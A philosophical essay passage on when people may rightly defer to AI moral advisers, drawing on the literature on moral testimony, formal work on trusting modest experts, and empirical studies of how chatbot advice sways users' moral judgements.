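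Enoch's argument depends on the daughters having good reason to think the adviser has better judgement. When they do, I think it defeats any attempt to turn Hills's argument into a ban on deferring. Hills does not argue for a ban in her survey. She compares someone without full moral understanding to someone who lacks temperance. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but someone who knows he can't stop should not try to imitate her. Similarly, some people should practise their own moral judgement, perhaps with advice, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, and then do it.

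### When the verdict is known to be right

Suppose Google released an app, Google Morals, that answered moral questions as readily as Google Maps gives directions. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, shares the common feeling that something would be wrong with using it. He wants an explanation that holds even if there are objective moral truths and some people know them.

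He doubts that the explanation is the difficulty of identifying moral experts. A man with amnesia who finds out what he used to think his wife's name was should probably believe it again. If he finds out that he used to think abortion wrong, it seems odd for him to adopt that belief, although he has no reason to suspect his former self of ignorance or of trying to manipulate him. Disagreement does not explain the oddity either, because deference looks worse still on points that almost nobody disputes, such as whether one may torture people for fun. (Sliwa would say that the man's ignorance is what disturbs us there.)

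Howell thinks the act of deferring is often right, and that any fault lies in the person who defers. As Hills summarises his account, a virtuous person's feelings, motives and beliefs fit together. Someone who learns from the app that she ought to give to the needy may have no wish to do it, and the belief may be unconnected to anything else she thinks. Hills is not persuaded that this problem is special to testimony. People can "just see" that something is right without caring much about it, and a true belief taken from someone else may be the first step towards a better character.

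Even when deferring gives Ruth the right verdict, she may not understand the reasons for it, and that understanding can matter to her father as well as to her. Suppose she knew for certain that he should stay at home. Deferring would get Monday's decision right, but his staying will require many smaller decisions, such as how often to telephone him, whether to take away his car keys, and what to say when he falls again. Understanding why his wish counted for so much would help her make them. She could also tell him why she had agreed, which he might value more than learning that her adviser had recommended it.

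How much is missing when someone defers depends on what she defers about. Howell, like Hills, has little objection to deference about the facts behind a moral verdict. He is more troubled by what he calls derivative deference. In his example, a person believes both that he should not lie and that he should honour his parents, so he asks a priest whether to lie when they ask if they were good parents. The priest works out which of the person's own values prevails. This is more troubling if the person doesn't know which values the priest is using. Howell is most troubled by foundational deference, in which someone takes on a new value that does not follow from those he already held.

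Ruth seems to be asking for the derivative kind of help, since she already cares about her father's safety and his wish. But she has only the adviser's word that it is weighing her values. If tendencies from its training instead determine how it balances safety against independence, Ruth may adopt a value without noticing. People also influence each other this way, but someone who consults a priest usually has a fair idea of what priests believe.

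### One decision and a habit of deferring

Knutzen observes that how a person first came to a moral belief matters less than why the person still holds it. If you tell me something about the mating habits of arctic foxes, I may believe it on your word for twenty years without being at fault. But if you tell me that hunting them to extinction is wrong, and twenty years later I can still give no reason except that you said so, that is disappointing. It would not be if I had taken your word at first and then thought the question through.

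Knutzen explains this with a presumption against moral deference, which other considerations can override. He draws the presumption from an ideal of intellectual independence that he finds in how adults bring up children. When a boy hits a girl, they tell him to stop and also ask how he would feel if she hit him. If a child has thought carefully but reached a mistaken moral belief, her parent may worry about the belief but not about her independence of mind. A person can therefore meet Knutzen's ideal while being mistaken, whereas Hills holds that nobody can understand why something is wrong unless it is wrong. Knutzen admits that finding the ideal in our educational practices does not yet justify it.

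The presumption applies only to people who are able to reflect, and it competes with other good uses of their time. Someone whose judgment will decline later in life may have reason to do her thinking early. Deferring at the outset also requires some urgency, because otherwise one can suspend belief and keep thinking. Ruth's decision is urgent, so she could act on the adviser's verdict this week and return to the question when she has slept. The committee could likewise treat this week's patients according to the ranking, then debate its criteria before the next shortage. Urgency would no longer justify the committee's deference if it were still adopting rankings unexamined three years later.

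In *Against Moral Deference*, Covaci (2019) argues that we should examine repeated deference rather than single acts of it. She describes practical deliberation as working out what to do by gathering the relevant considerations, imagining how the options would turn out, and weighing them against one's aims. She argues that exercising and developing this capacity are valuable, and that repeated deference interferes with both because each time a person defers, she skips some or all of the deliberation she would otherwise have done. Since interfering with something valuable is bad as far as it goes, so is repeated deference, though other considerations may outweigh this.

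Covaci thinks deliberating is useful, partly because a reliable adviser is not always at hand, and partly because even quick judgement develops from earlier deliberation. An experienced teacher knows at once how to handle a misbehaving pupil because he has thought about such pupils before. She also thinks deliberating matters for its own sake. She suspects that many people would refuse a pill that gave them exactly the answers they would have reached by deliberating, because they shape their values and aims by deliberating and taking the pill would mean giving up that kind of life.

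The pill example is persuasive about deferring throughout a whole life, but much less so about deferring in any one part of it. A person who defers on one kind of question may spend the time she saves deliberating about another, and choosing whom to trust also takes deliberation. How far a habit of deferring weakens someone's judgement therefore depends partly on the empirical question of what else she does with it. Covaci also extends her argument beyond morality to deference about one's own interests and about art. If she is right, a person who lets an adviser choose all her holidays and paintings has some of the same problem as one who lets it settle her duties.

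### Advisers that prompt and advisers that command

Some philosophers have asked for a different kind of machine because they fear that people will lose moral skill by consulting machines. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) adopt the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea of moral deskilling. Moral skill needs repeated practice, so people who hand their moral problems to a machine may become less able to solve them, even if they behave well in the meantime. If the machine then became unavailable, they would have no skill of their own to rely on.

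Landes and colleagues compare moral deskilling to the effects of GPS, citing a study that linked habitual use to worse spatial memory. They offer no such measurement for moral judgement, so their case rests on analogy. They consider moral deskilling the more serious loss because they see moral skill as part of being human. Someone who can no longer read a map may gain something more useful in exchange, but in their view getting better at cooking or driving would not make up for losing moral skill.

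Their proposal distinguishes telling from showing. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she relies on his word, but if he points at the window, she sees for herself. They call an adviser that issues verdicts an authority machine, and one that helps people make up their own minds an inspiration machine. An inspiration machine need not be an expert, or even sincere. Suppose Rahij often jokes that Sonja botched the statistics in her latest paper, and one day the joke makes her think back and find a real mistake. She learns something from him although he had no idea that it was true. If an adviser works in this way, there is much less reason to worry about its competence and good will, because the user checks its output with her own judgement. She must still regard that output as worth thinking about, or she will ignore it.

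Landes and colleagues favour a Socratic adviser, a design from earlier work by Lara and Deckers. It would supply relevant facts, point out contradictions and ask for reasons, without saying what to do. Landes and colleagues reject advisers that apply values the user has entered beforehand. They think such a machine would make people complacent, because users already tend to believe their values are better than other people's and the machine would never ask them to reconsider. Yet it ought to be among the less troubling machines on Howell's ranking, since it works from the user's own commitments. Both points seem fair, because a machine that uses Ruth's values is less likely to replace them but also less likely to improve them.

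The Socratic design suits a person with time to learn. Landes and colleagues explicitly ask whether people become better moral agents, not whether they do the right thing. Ruth needs to do the right thing this week. If she is too exhausted and frightened to judge well, an adviser that only asks questions still leaves the decision to her. Landes and colleagues also acknowledge that a question can imply a judgment, as when someone asks whether you are sure you want the steak. A Socratic adviser could steer Ruth by its choice of questions, and she would find that harder to resist than an open recommendation because she would believe she had reached the conclusion herself.

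How the user responds to the output matters as much as its form. Ruth could argue with a flat verdict, or copy out the conclusion that a series of questions was plainly leading to. Landes and colleagues recognise this, and admit that their design conflicts with the usual expectation that an assistant should make choices easier.

Under a less restrictive arrangement, sometimes called epistemic heed, the adviser gives its verdict but the user also works out her own answer. She compares the two, tries to understand the reasons for any difference, and takes seriously the possibility that the adviser is the better judge. The comparison is a better guide to how confident she should be if she writes her answer down before reading the adviser's. The extra work is worth doing even when the adviser is right and it adds nothing to the decision, because it keeps her in practice for later decisions, including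 those for which no good adviser is available.

Heeding reduces the number of conflicts between accuracy and independence but does not eliminate them. Suppose Ruth has compared the two answers, followed the reasons as far as she can, and still thinks her father should move. She must either defer to the adviser or act on her own judgment and accept a greater risk of wronging him. Such cases may be common if the adviser really is superhuman, since some of its reasons could be beyond her.

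### Which objections forbid deference

None of the objections considered here, including those of Hills, Howell, Knutzen and Covaci, rules out Ruth deferring once, on a decision that cannot wait, to an adviser she has good grounds to think the better judge. On these objections, deferring still has a drawback, which is more serious for some people than for others. Ruth will probably face this decision only once. The drawback is more serious for a newly qualified doctor who lets an adviser settle such questions, because she will meet them for the next forty years and her patients will depend on what she has learned.

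Knutzen's presumption comes closer to forbidding deference. It counts against deferring when the matter is not urgent and the person could think it through with reasonable effort, and against continuing to defer long after the urgency has passed. The committee also owes the families an explanation. Secondhand reasons may be enough if the members endorse them and can state them, but a ranking without reasons is not enough, even if it is accurate.

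The objection from habit applies more to deferring to AI than to deferring to people. Friends tire of being asked and sometimes tell you to make up your own mind, while an AI adviser is available at any time, for any question. This constant availability weakens one of the reasons Covaci gives for deliberating, since people who always have an adviser have less need to manage without one. But it also makes it easier for them to stop deliberating altogether.

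It also matters how many people defer to the same adviser. Landes and colleagues cite Iskra Fileva's argument that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, because a community finds its mistakes by having many people look for them, and those who only defer free-ride on the rest. When Peter takes his housemates' word, he relies on a few people whom others in the house can contradict. If a large part of a population consults the same adviser, the adviser's mistakes will reach all of them at once, and fewer of them will be in the habit of checking.

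## Recognised limits, in the person and in the adviser

To have good grounds for thinking an adviser is the better judge, a person needs to know something about their own judgement. The adviser also needs to show where its judgement becomes unreliable, or Ruth will keep following it when she should stop.

### What could show Ruth that she judges badly

A driver who takes a wrong turning usually finds out within a few minutes, but nobody will ever tell Ruth the right answer about her father, so she has to look for indirect evidence.

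Peter had the best kind, since he had sometimes come to see for himself that his housemates were right. Ruth may remember something similar, perhaps an operation she talked her father into and later thought he should have decided on himself. But hindsight depends heavily on how things turned out. If she leaves him at home on Monday and he falls on Tuesday, she will think she decided badly, even if the decision was right when she made it.

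A contradiction shows that someone has made an error, even if we don't know which answer is correct. If Ruth says yes to a question on Monday and no to the same question on Thursday, and nothing relevant has changed, she was wrong once. Someone who contradicts herself on 30% of the yes-or-no questions she answers twice must be wrong in at least 15% of her answers to them. The true figure could be much higher, since people can be consistently wrong. The same test works on an adviser, but it gives only a minimum error rate for the person and for the adviser, so it cannot show which of them is wrong less often.

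Ruth also knows that she is frightened and has hardly slept, and she may simply feel unsure. People seem to act on that feeling. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 younger and older adults about two standard dilemmas. In one, a person can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. After participants answered, ChatGPT argued for the opposite answer, and 32% changed sides on the switch and 37% on the footbridge. Those who had been less confident, or had found the question harder, were more likely to change sides. General trust in AI made no difference. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, reports a similar pattern from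 two studies with 1,925 participants. People who were especially afraid of being wrong were more open to advice from both experts and ChatGPT, and this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI.

These people were deferring because they doubted themselves, not because they thought highly of the adviser. To defer sensibly, they also needed reason to think the adviser's judgment was better than their own. Neither result can show that the doubters were the people who needed help, because the dilemmas have no agreed answers. Tamura and colleagues also found that older adults with lower cognitive functioning were more likely to be persuaded by ChatGPT on the footbridge dilemma. If Ruth's father consulted the adviser himself on one of his bad days, he might be both easier to persuade than usual and less able to tell whether he should be persuaded.

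### Whether people notice when they defer

The best-known experiment on this dates from December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked the chatbot in various words whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against, and they kept three answers on each side. Each participant read one of the six answers with either the switch or the footbridge dilemma, and was told that it came from ChatGPT or from a moral adviser. The researchers recruited 1,851 US residents and, as planned in advance, analysed only the 767 who could afterwards correctly identify the adviser and the advice.

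Participants' judgements followed the advice in both dilemmas, and almost as closely when they knew that a chatbot had written it. In the footbridge dilemma, the majority took whichever side the advice took. Yet 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without it. Many of them were probably right, so that figure alone is little evidence that they underestimated the advice's influence. The judgements they said they would have made without advice are better evidence. If participants could discount the advice, those judgements should not have depended on which advice they had read. But they still differed in the direction of the advice, in most comparisons by about as much as the actual judgements did.

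Participants also thought others were more easily swayed than they were, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the other participants. A person's general opinion of her own moral judgement is therefore a poor guide to its limits. The experiment used an early model and an emergency that almost nobody faces, and it excluded the least attentive participants, so it is weak evidence of how strongly today's advisers influence people. It provides better evidence about memory, because people who had read the advice could no longer say what they would have thought without it. This is another reason for Ruth to write down her own answer first.

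In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas to investigate why the advice works. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people in Britain read advice written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, but some were told that a philosopher with a doctorate had written it. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but attributing the advice to him did not make it more persuasive.

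In the second experiment, 490 people first asked a system called AdviceAI their own questions. It gave half of them sensible answers and the rest absurd ones, such as suggesting daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates were not doing their share. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the sensible version's advice at 38 and the absurd version's at −33. Both versions then gave the same ordinary advice about the laptop or a used car. Although people had noticed the absurd version's bad record, the experiment found no difference in how much the two versions influenced them.

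One way for Ruth to tell conviction from deference was to imagine the adviser withdrawing its verdict but leaving its argument. The third experiment instead kept the verdict and removed the argument. AdviceAI told 663 people to choose the selfish option. Some also got good reasons, some got a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and some got nonsense, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply. The verdict moved people about as much with the neutral restatement as with good reasons. The average answer across these two groups fell from 25 to 17, on a scale from −50 (wholly selfish) to 50 (wholly altruistic). The nonsense moved people about 7 points toward altruism. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer unless something is obviously wrong with it.

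This may overstate the case a little. The restated dilemma mentioned the $300 again, and the higher price is the main reason for breaking the promise, so some people may have reconsidered it, but they had known the price when they first answered. Their own reports did not help explain what had happened. Most said the advice had not affected their answer, and those who got good reasons said they had rethought more, although their answers had changed no more than the others' had. If Ruth feels that the adviser's reasons convinced her, that feeling is weak evidence that they did.

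Repeated conversations with an adviser can also change the judgement a person would use to check it. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to create two advisers, one arguing from moral rules that hold whatever the consequences and the other from the greatest overall well-being. The 124 participants first answered 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the advisers and answered again, and two weeks after that they answered alone again. The researchers used the pattern of answers to estimate separately how strongly each person leaned towards rules and towards consequences. Each adviser strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and by 0.98 in their leaning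 towards consequences. Two weeks later the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. A second experiment found effects on people's views of public policy.

A good teacher might have the same lasting effect, so the change is not bad in itself. (Some participants may also have remembered their answers to the same 20 dilemmas.) But the change weakens a check that Ruth might want to use, which is whether she and the adviser agree. Their agreement is reassuring only to the extent that they make their mistakes independently. If Ruth learned from the adviser how much an old man's wishes should count, agreeing with it should reassure her much less.

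Evidence from real conversations supports this. Sharma and colleagues graded how far Claude users handed over their value judgements. In mild cases, users occasionally asked for the assistant's opinion; in moderate cases, they regularly let it decide what was right or wrong; and in severe cases, they said things like "I only trust your ethical guidance". About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

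The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found false beliefs that users had acted on, and messages that users had sent and then regretted ("it wasn't me"), but no case of a distorted value judgement. This absence is weak evidence, because their method relied on signs such as regret within the same conversation, and someone who has taken on an adviser's values may no longer hold the values that would lead them to regret it. Users can't rely on feeling dissatisfied either, because they gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. The potential for harm also rose with the user's distress. Ruth's exhaustion is a reason for her to seek a better judge, but it also makes her more likely to accept one too easily.

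### An adviser that doubts itself

An adviser that is honest about its limits will sometimes have to admit that it may not be the one to follow. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deference Done Better* that this admission need not be a reason against deferring to it. They call an expert modest if it is not certain that its own opinions are the ones to defer to, and they ask what deferring to such an expert could mean.

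Suppose Ruth consults two AI systems that disagree. She knows that one of them, the expert, is the better judge of cases like hers, but she doesn't know which one it is. The first system is 70% confident that it is the expert.

The traditional principle, Reflection, requires Ruth to adopt the expert's opinions as her own, given any hypothesis about what those opinions are:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q)

Here π stands for Ruth's probabilities, P for the expert's probabilities (whatever they are), ρ for a particular set of probabilities, and q for any claim. The vertical bar means "given that".

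Let ρ be the first system's opinions, and let q be the claim that the first system is the expert. Given that the expert's opinions are the first system's, Ruth must be certain that the first system is the expert, so the left side is 1. The right side is the first system's confidence in that claim, which is 0.7. Reflection requires the two sides to be equal, so it rules out deferring to anyone who might be modest, although people do this all the time.

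New Reflection repairs the contradiction:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ)

Ruth now adopts the opinions the expert would have after learning that its opinions were the expert's. If the first system learned this about its own opinions, it would also become certain that it was the expert, so both sides are 1.

However, New Reflection permits too much. Suppose Ruth gives a probability of 0.5 to claim A, that her father understands the choice he is making, and 0.5 to claim B, that he does not. She also knows that the expert always gives 0.2 to the true claim and 0.8 to the false one.

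| | If A is true | If B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's confidence in A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Expert's confidence in B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Claim the expert would bet on | B | A |
| Result of an even bet of 1 | −1 | −1 |

If Ruth learns that the expert's confidence in A is 0.2, she can work out that A is true. The expert would work it out too if it learned its own confidence. Their opinions would then match, so New Reflection counts Ruth as deferring. But the expert has not learned this, and its actual advice always favours the wrong answer. She would lose every bet it placed for her, but could expect to break even by guessing.

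Dorst and colleagues therefore start from decisions, with the slogan "deferring opinions is deferring decisions". To defer to an expert, on their account, is to prefer, for any decision you might face, that the expert's probabilities be used to make it instead of your own. They then show that this preference is equivalent to a principle about opinions, Total Trust:

E<sub>π</sub>(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t

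E<sub>π</sub> is Ruth's estimate and E is the expert's. If she learns only that the expert's estimate of something is at least a certain amount, her own estimate should be at least that amount too. The expert in the table fails this test because if Ruth learns that its confidence in A is at least 0.8, she should become at least 0.8 confident in A, but she knows that A is false whenever the expert is that confident in it. An expert that gave 0.9 to A when A was true, and 0.8 to B when B was true, would pass, even though it would never be certain that its own opinions were the expert's.

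An example shows half of the equivalence. Suppose Ruth may have to sell her father's house to pay for care, and can choose between an auction and a fixed offer of just under £300,000. The expert would choose the auction whenever it expected at least £300,000. If Total Trust fails here, Ruth might expect the auction to bring only £280,000 in those cases, so she would do better to take the fixed offer every time than to let the expert choose. Dorst and colleagues prove the other half, that Total Trust guarantees the preference for every decision, for any finite set of possibilities. They also show that Total Trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

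The principle covers quantities as well as yes-or-no claims, which matters. In one of their examples, a person trusts an expert about every yes-or-no claim, but the expert would accept a gamble on which she expects to lose. She thinks it has a 17% chance of winning 29, a 56% chance of losing 3 and a 27% chance of losing 13, for an average loss of 0.26. An adviser with an excellent record on yes-or-no questions could therefore still be a bad one to let decide, if much more is at stake in some outcomes than in others.

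Ruth need not reject an adviser for saying "I may be wrong about this." She should care whether it tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

### Deference on some questions only

So far we have assumed that Ruth defers to the expert about everything. In practice, people nearly always defer only on some questions. They believe a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain, for example, but not about whether food has gone bad. When deference is limited in this way, Total Trust is a weaker requirement than Reflection, even if the expert has no doubts about itself.

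Suppose a forecaster gives a 75% or 100% chance of rain on 60 days. It rains on all 10 of the days when she says 100%, and on 35 of the 50 days when she says 75%. If you learn only that her forecast is at least 75%, you should be 75% confident of rain, because it rained on 45 of the 60 days. That is what Total Trust requires. But if you learn that her forecast is exactly 75%, you should be only 70% confident, because it rained on 35 of those 50 days. You might still rather use her forecasts than your own guess for any decision about rain, provided her low forecasts are trustworthy too. You would do better still to treat her 75% forecasts as 70%.

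This helps the total evidence view in its dispute with pre-emption. A person can regard an adviser as better in every decision of a certain kind and still have something to add, if she knows how its confidence relates to the truth. Ruth lacks that knowledge, because she has never seen the adviser's record on cases like her father's. (For local deference, Dorst and colleagues prove the link between Total Trust and accuracy, but the full link with decisions remains a conjecture.)

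The forecaster is also easy to use because her subject has a clear boundary. Ruth might reasonably trust an adviser about how people in her father's condition fare in care homes, but not about how much his unhappiness there would matter. The adviser may deal with both questions in the same sentence, and unless it marks which part answers which, she can't defer to it on the first alone.

### Whose aims the decision serves

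In the theorem, the expert supplies probabilities and the person who defers supplies the aims. Each option has a value for her in each possible situation, and the expert's opinions affect only how likely she thinks each situation is. This suits the sale of a house, where Ruth knows she wants more money, but not the question of whether her father's wish should outweigh his safety, where she is asking what to aim at. An adviser that settles this for her also supplies some of the values, and the theorem does not cover those.

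One possible repair is to assign probabilities to rival moral views, as well as to ordinary facts. The adviser might be 70% confident that Ruth's father's wish to stay at home should prevail and 30% confident that his safety should. Let W be how bad it would be to move him if his wish should prevail, and S how bad it would be to leave him at home if his safety should. Moving him then has an expected badness of 0.7W, and leaving him has an expected badness of 0.3S. Ruth should move him if 0.3S is greater than 0.7W, that is, if S is more than about 2.3 times W.

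The calculation works only if S and W are on the same scale. Even if overriding a competent man is a grave wrong on one view, that does not settle how it compares with a broken hip on a view that puts safety first. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison. If Ruth sets the exchange rate between the two views herself, she has made a large part of the value judgement she hoped to hand over. If the adviser sets it, she could treat different rates as further possibilities, but she would then have to compare the stakes across those. She could also count the two wrongs as equal and follow the likelier view, which would leave her father at home, but counting them as equal also sets an exchange rate.

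Ruth can still defer to the adviser about what to believe. If there is a truth about whether overriding her father would be wrong, the adviser's confidence that it would be wrong can be more accurate than hers, whatever the stakes. So the theory gives more support to believing an adviser's moral verdict than to letting the adviser decide.

### Whether language models signal their limits

An adviser is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the claims it holds with 70% confidence are true. Researchers can check this on questions with known answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that current models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. The study did not test moral questions, but the pattern is worrying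 for Ruth, who consults an adviser because her question is hard.

Moral questions have no agreed set of answers, so researchers usually compare models' answers with people's. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to each option in a dilemma with the proportions of people who chose it. Larger models tended to agree more often with people's choices, but their confidence did not necessarily match the spread of human opinion. Some small, older models, including one from Meta's Llama 2 family, matched the spread fairly well. The study attributes this to the models choosing somewhat at random, rather than recognising that a dilemma was hard. An adviser may therefore sound uncertain without having recognised any difficulty.

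*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) used detailed real-life dilemmas and found that models' judgments matched people's where people agreed with each other. Where people were divided, the models' judgments tended towards the majority opinion and did not reflect the range of views. A prompting method that made the models draw on more values reduced the gap substantially.

Human disagreement is only a rough substitute for a right answer. If 70% of people think that Ruth should leave her father at home, it does not follow that an adviser should be 70% confident that she should, because the majority might be plainly wrong. But wide disagreement among thoughtful people is usually a reason for caution, and an adviser that conceals it deprives Ruth of a useful warning.

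*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) is closer to the hospital committee's case. It asked people and language models to choose between patients who needed a transplant, and tested several versions of an option to express indecision, including "I need more information". The models rarely chose any of them. A committee that receives a complete ranking of its five patients should therefore not conclude that the files contained enough information to rank them.

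Recognising that something is missing is a separate skill from judging well, and researchers have seldom tested it. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) did so by having models identify the morally relevant features of a case and say whether they needed more information, as well as give a verdict. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that models reason better about dilemmas than critics have claimed, but even if they do, a user still needs to know when that reasoning rests on an incomplete account. In Ruth's case, a good adviser would ask whether a doctor had assessed her father's understanding on one of his better days.

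Advisers may also react to details they should ignore. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that irrelevant material shifted models' moral judgements, and that unpleasant material in particular made them choose worse actions and disapprove more of other people's behaviour. Ruth can test for this more easily in the adviser than in herself, because a new conversation need not carry over memory of the old one. She could remove an irrelevant grim detail, such as the dead bird she found on her father's doorstep, and ask again in a new conversation. If the verdict changes, she has found a limit the adviser did not report.

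## Demonstrated competence where answers cannot be checked

If an adviser changes its verdict because of a dead bird, Ruth has a reason not to rely on it. If the verdict stays the same, she learns much less, because a bad judge can also be consistent. Demonstrated competence requires evidence available to her that the adviser judges well on questions like hers. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can have such evidence on a pure value question, even when the adviser is human.

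### The credentials problem

Anyone with a window can check a weather forecaster's record. People can see whether it rained without knowing any meteorology, so they have an independent check, a way of telling whether she was right that uses neither her judgement nor their own judgement on the same question. Sarah McGrath argues that moral judgement allows no such check. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, quotes her remark that we have no moral counterpart of an eye exam to tell us whose vision is faulty. Michael Cholbi uses a similar thought to argue that moral experts are useless to the people who need them, which he calls the credentials problem. Put together, their arguments run as follows:

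1. Someone who is not an expert needs an independent check to identify one.
2. Morality offers no independent check.
3. So only moral experts can identify moral experts.
4. Moral experts do not need a moral expert's advice.
5. So nobody who needs a moral expert can identify one.

Cholbi grants that there may be moral experts and that they can recognise each other, but he argues that other people cannot tell good moral advice from bad. Looking at the adviser's reasons doesn't help them, because telling good moral reasons from bad takes the same discernment.

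The claim that experts do not need other experts is the easiest to attack. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, defends it by pointing out that two quantum physicists don't need to take each other's word about quantum physics, since each can check what the other says. He also considers a lawyer who hires another lawyer because she would represent herself badly. In his view, her closeness to the case makes her a non-expert on it, so she is not an expert deferring to another expert.

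Nguyen replies that expertise comes in degrees, and that people who have some often need more. In one example, he must decide at once whether to report a student for plagiarism. His friend Samantha nearly always reaches the same conclusions as he does, but she takes moments and he takes a month, so he does as she says. In another, he knows that he misjudges what is racially insensitive, so he drops a Halloween costume because his friend Jed objects to it. He can't check Jed's judgement on that subject, but he has found it good on the subjects where he can.

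Cholbi's example of the lawyer also supports Nguyen. She may not be an expert in her own case, but she still knows enough law to choose a good lawyer. Similarly, exhaustion may have spoiled Ruth's judgement about her father, but she still knows something about good and bad advice, and she could have chosen an adviser before his first fall, when her judgement was better. Cholbi himself thinks nearly everyone knows that it is generally wrong to deceive people, injure them or break promises to them. His argument may show that a complete moral novice could not find help, but few people are complete moral novices.

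### Judging an adviser by its explanations

Paulina Sliwa rejects the demand for an independent check because it would apply equally to our own moral judgement, which we cannot independently check either. If the lack of a check made it impossible to assess a judge's reliability, Ruth could not assess her own, and she would have no more reason to trust herself than to trust an adviser. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that relying on oneself is the safe choice when no check is available. However, it shows only that Ruth and the adviser face the same problem, and she still needs to know which of them judges better.

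Julia Driver suggests that we can identify moral experts as we identify experts on art, by how convincing we find their explanations. Nguyen gives three examples of how this might work. His academic adviser keeps producing arguments that he recognises, after thinking about them, as better than his own. One friend explains his moral intuitions more clearly than he can. Another points out details in a painting that he had missed and that change how he sees it. Similarly, Ruth has a reason to rate an adviser above herself if it often starts from a different answer and often persuades her once she has thought it over. If she rated advisers only by how often they agreed with her, none could come out better than she does.

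Being convinced by an AI adviser may be poor evidence that its reasons are good. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, a verdict without reasons moved people about as much as a verdict with good reasons, and people misreported what had influenced them. Ruth can protect herself a little by asking for the best case for moving her father in one conversation and the best case for leaving him at home in another. If she is convinced by whichever one she read last, being convinced is not evidence that the adviser understands anything.

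A convincing explanation would not be enough for Cholbi, who argues that a moral expert must know the correct or best moral theory and use it to support her advice. His reason is that people usually consult an expert when their intuitions conflict and they need a principle to sort them out. The philosopher Dien Ho objects that physicists count as experts even though quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible. Cholbi answers that rival physical theories can share the same successful predictions, whereas people consult moral experts when they disagree about what is right in the case before them, which is the moral equivalent of the observations. Even if Cholbi is right about human experts, his requirement is little use for testing an AI adviser. A language model will argue from Kant or from utilitarianism on request, and Ruth could tell whether it had picked the correct theory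 only if she already knew which theory that was.

Alvin Goldman has asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, such as two climatologists with rival proposals. As Nguyen summarises him, the novice can't assess their evidence or their criticisms of each other. She can see who answers every point, but skill in debate is only loosely connected with knowledge. This sign is especially poor with language models, which almost always produce an answer. She could count the experts on each side only if she already knew who the experts were. A count of AI systems would mean even less, because developers train many of them on much the same text. Goldman thinks a track record is the most promising evidence, but McGrath's question of how anyone could check a moral track record applies here too.

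### Looking for a check in people's lives

Outsiders can check some subjects only indirectly, through links to subjects whose results they can see. Most of us could not tell good particle physics from nonsense, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this indirect calibration. Nguyen thinks ethics probably lacks such links, since no other field seems to depend on its results. He uses the term "cognitive island" for a subject that outsiders can test neither directly nor through such a link.

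The factual part of a mixed question can be checked. The committee can check whether the adviser's past prognoses came true, and a geriatrician could check what it tells Ruth about heart drugs and falls. A poor factual record is enough to disqualify an adviser, because even one with good values will recommend the drug for the wrong patient if its prognoses are false. But an adviser may get the facts right and still have poor judgement about values, just as a brilliant cardiologist may be callous.

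We might check the moral part by looking at what happens to people who follow the advice. Suppose a man who has fallen out with his brother does what a neighbour suggests, and within a few months the two are having dinner again, although little else in their lives has changed. Our ordinary knowledge of people suggests that the advice was right. If most people the neighbour advises fare as well, the best explanation may be that she knows how people ought to treat one another. An observer needs some moral knowledge to count a reconciliation as an improvement, but far less than he would need to give the advice himself, so he may be able to identify a moral expert without being one.

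This kind of feedback works best in a close community, where people know both what the neighbour advised and how things turned out. AI developers have records of enormous numbers of conversations but seldom learn what happened afterwards. They could ask willing users six months later how things went, which would give them a far larger sample than any village has.

But the right choice is not always the one that makes the advised person's life go well. An adviser that told every exhausted daughter to do whatever was easiest for her might leave many of them contented. To correct for this, the developers would have to ask about the fathers too, and then decide how much of a father's unhappiness a daughter's relief could outweigh, which is the kind of question they wanted the check to settle. Developers can use feedback to judge advice that leaves everyone better off or everyone worse off. Ruth's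 father will lose either his home or some of his safety, so feedback would be less useful to her than it was to the brothers.

### Choosing advisers by a flawed standard

If nothing outside a person's own moral judgement can tell her whom to trust, a flaw in that judgement will affect her choice of advisers. Nguyen thinks this is the real danger of a cognitive island. Someone with a fairly sound moral sense can find advisers who improve it, while a committed racist will find even more fanatical racists and learn from them.

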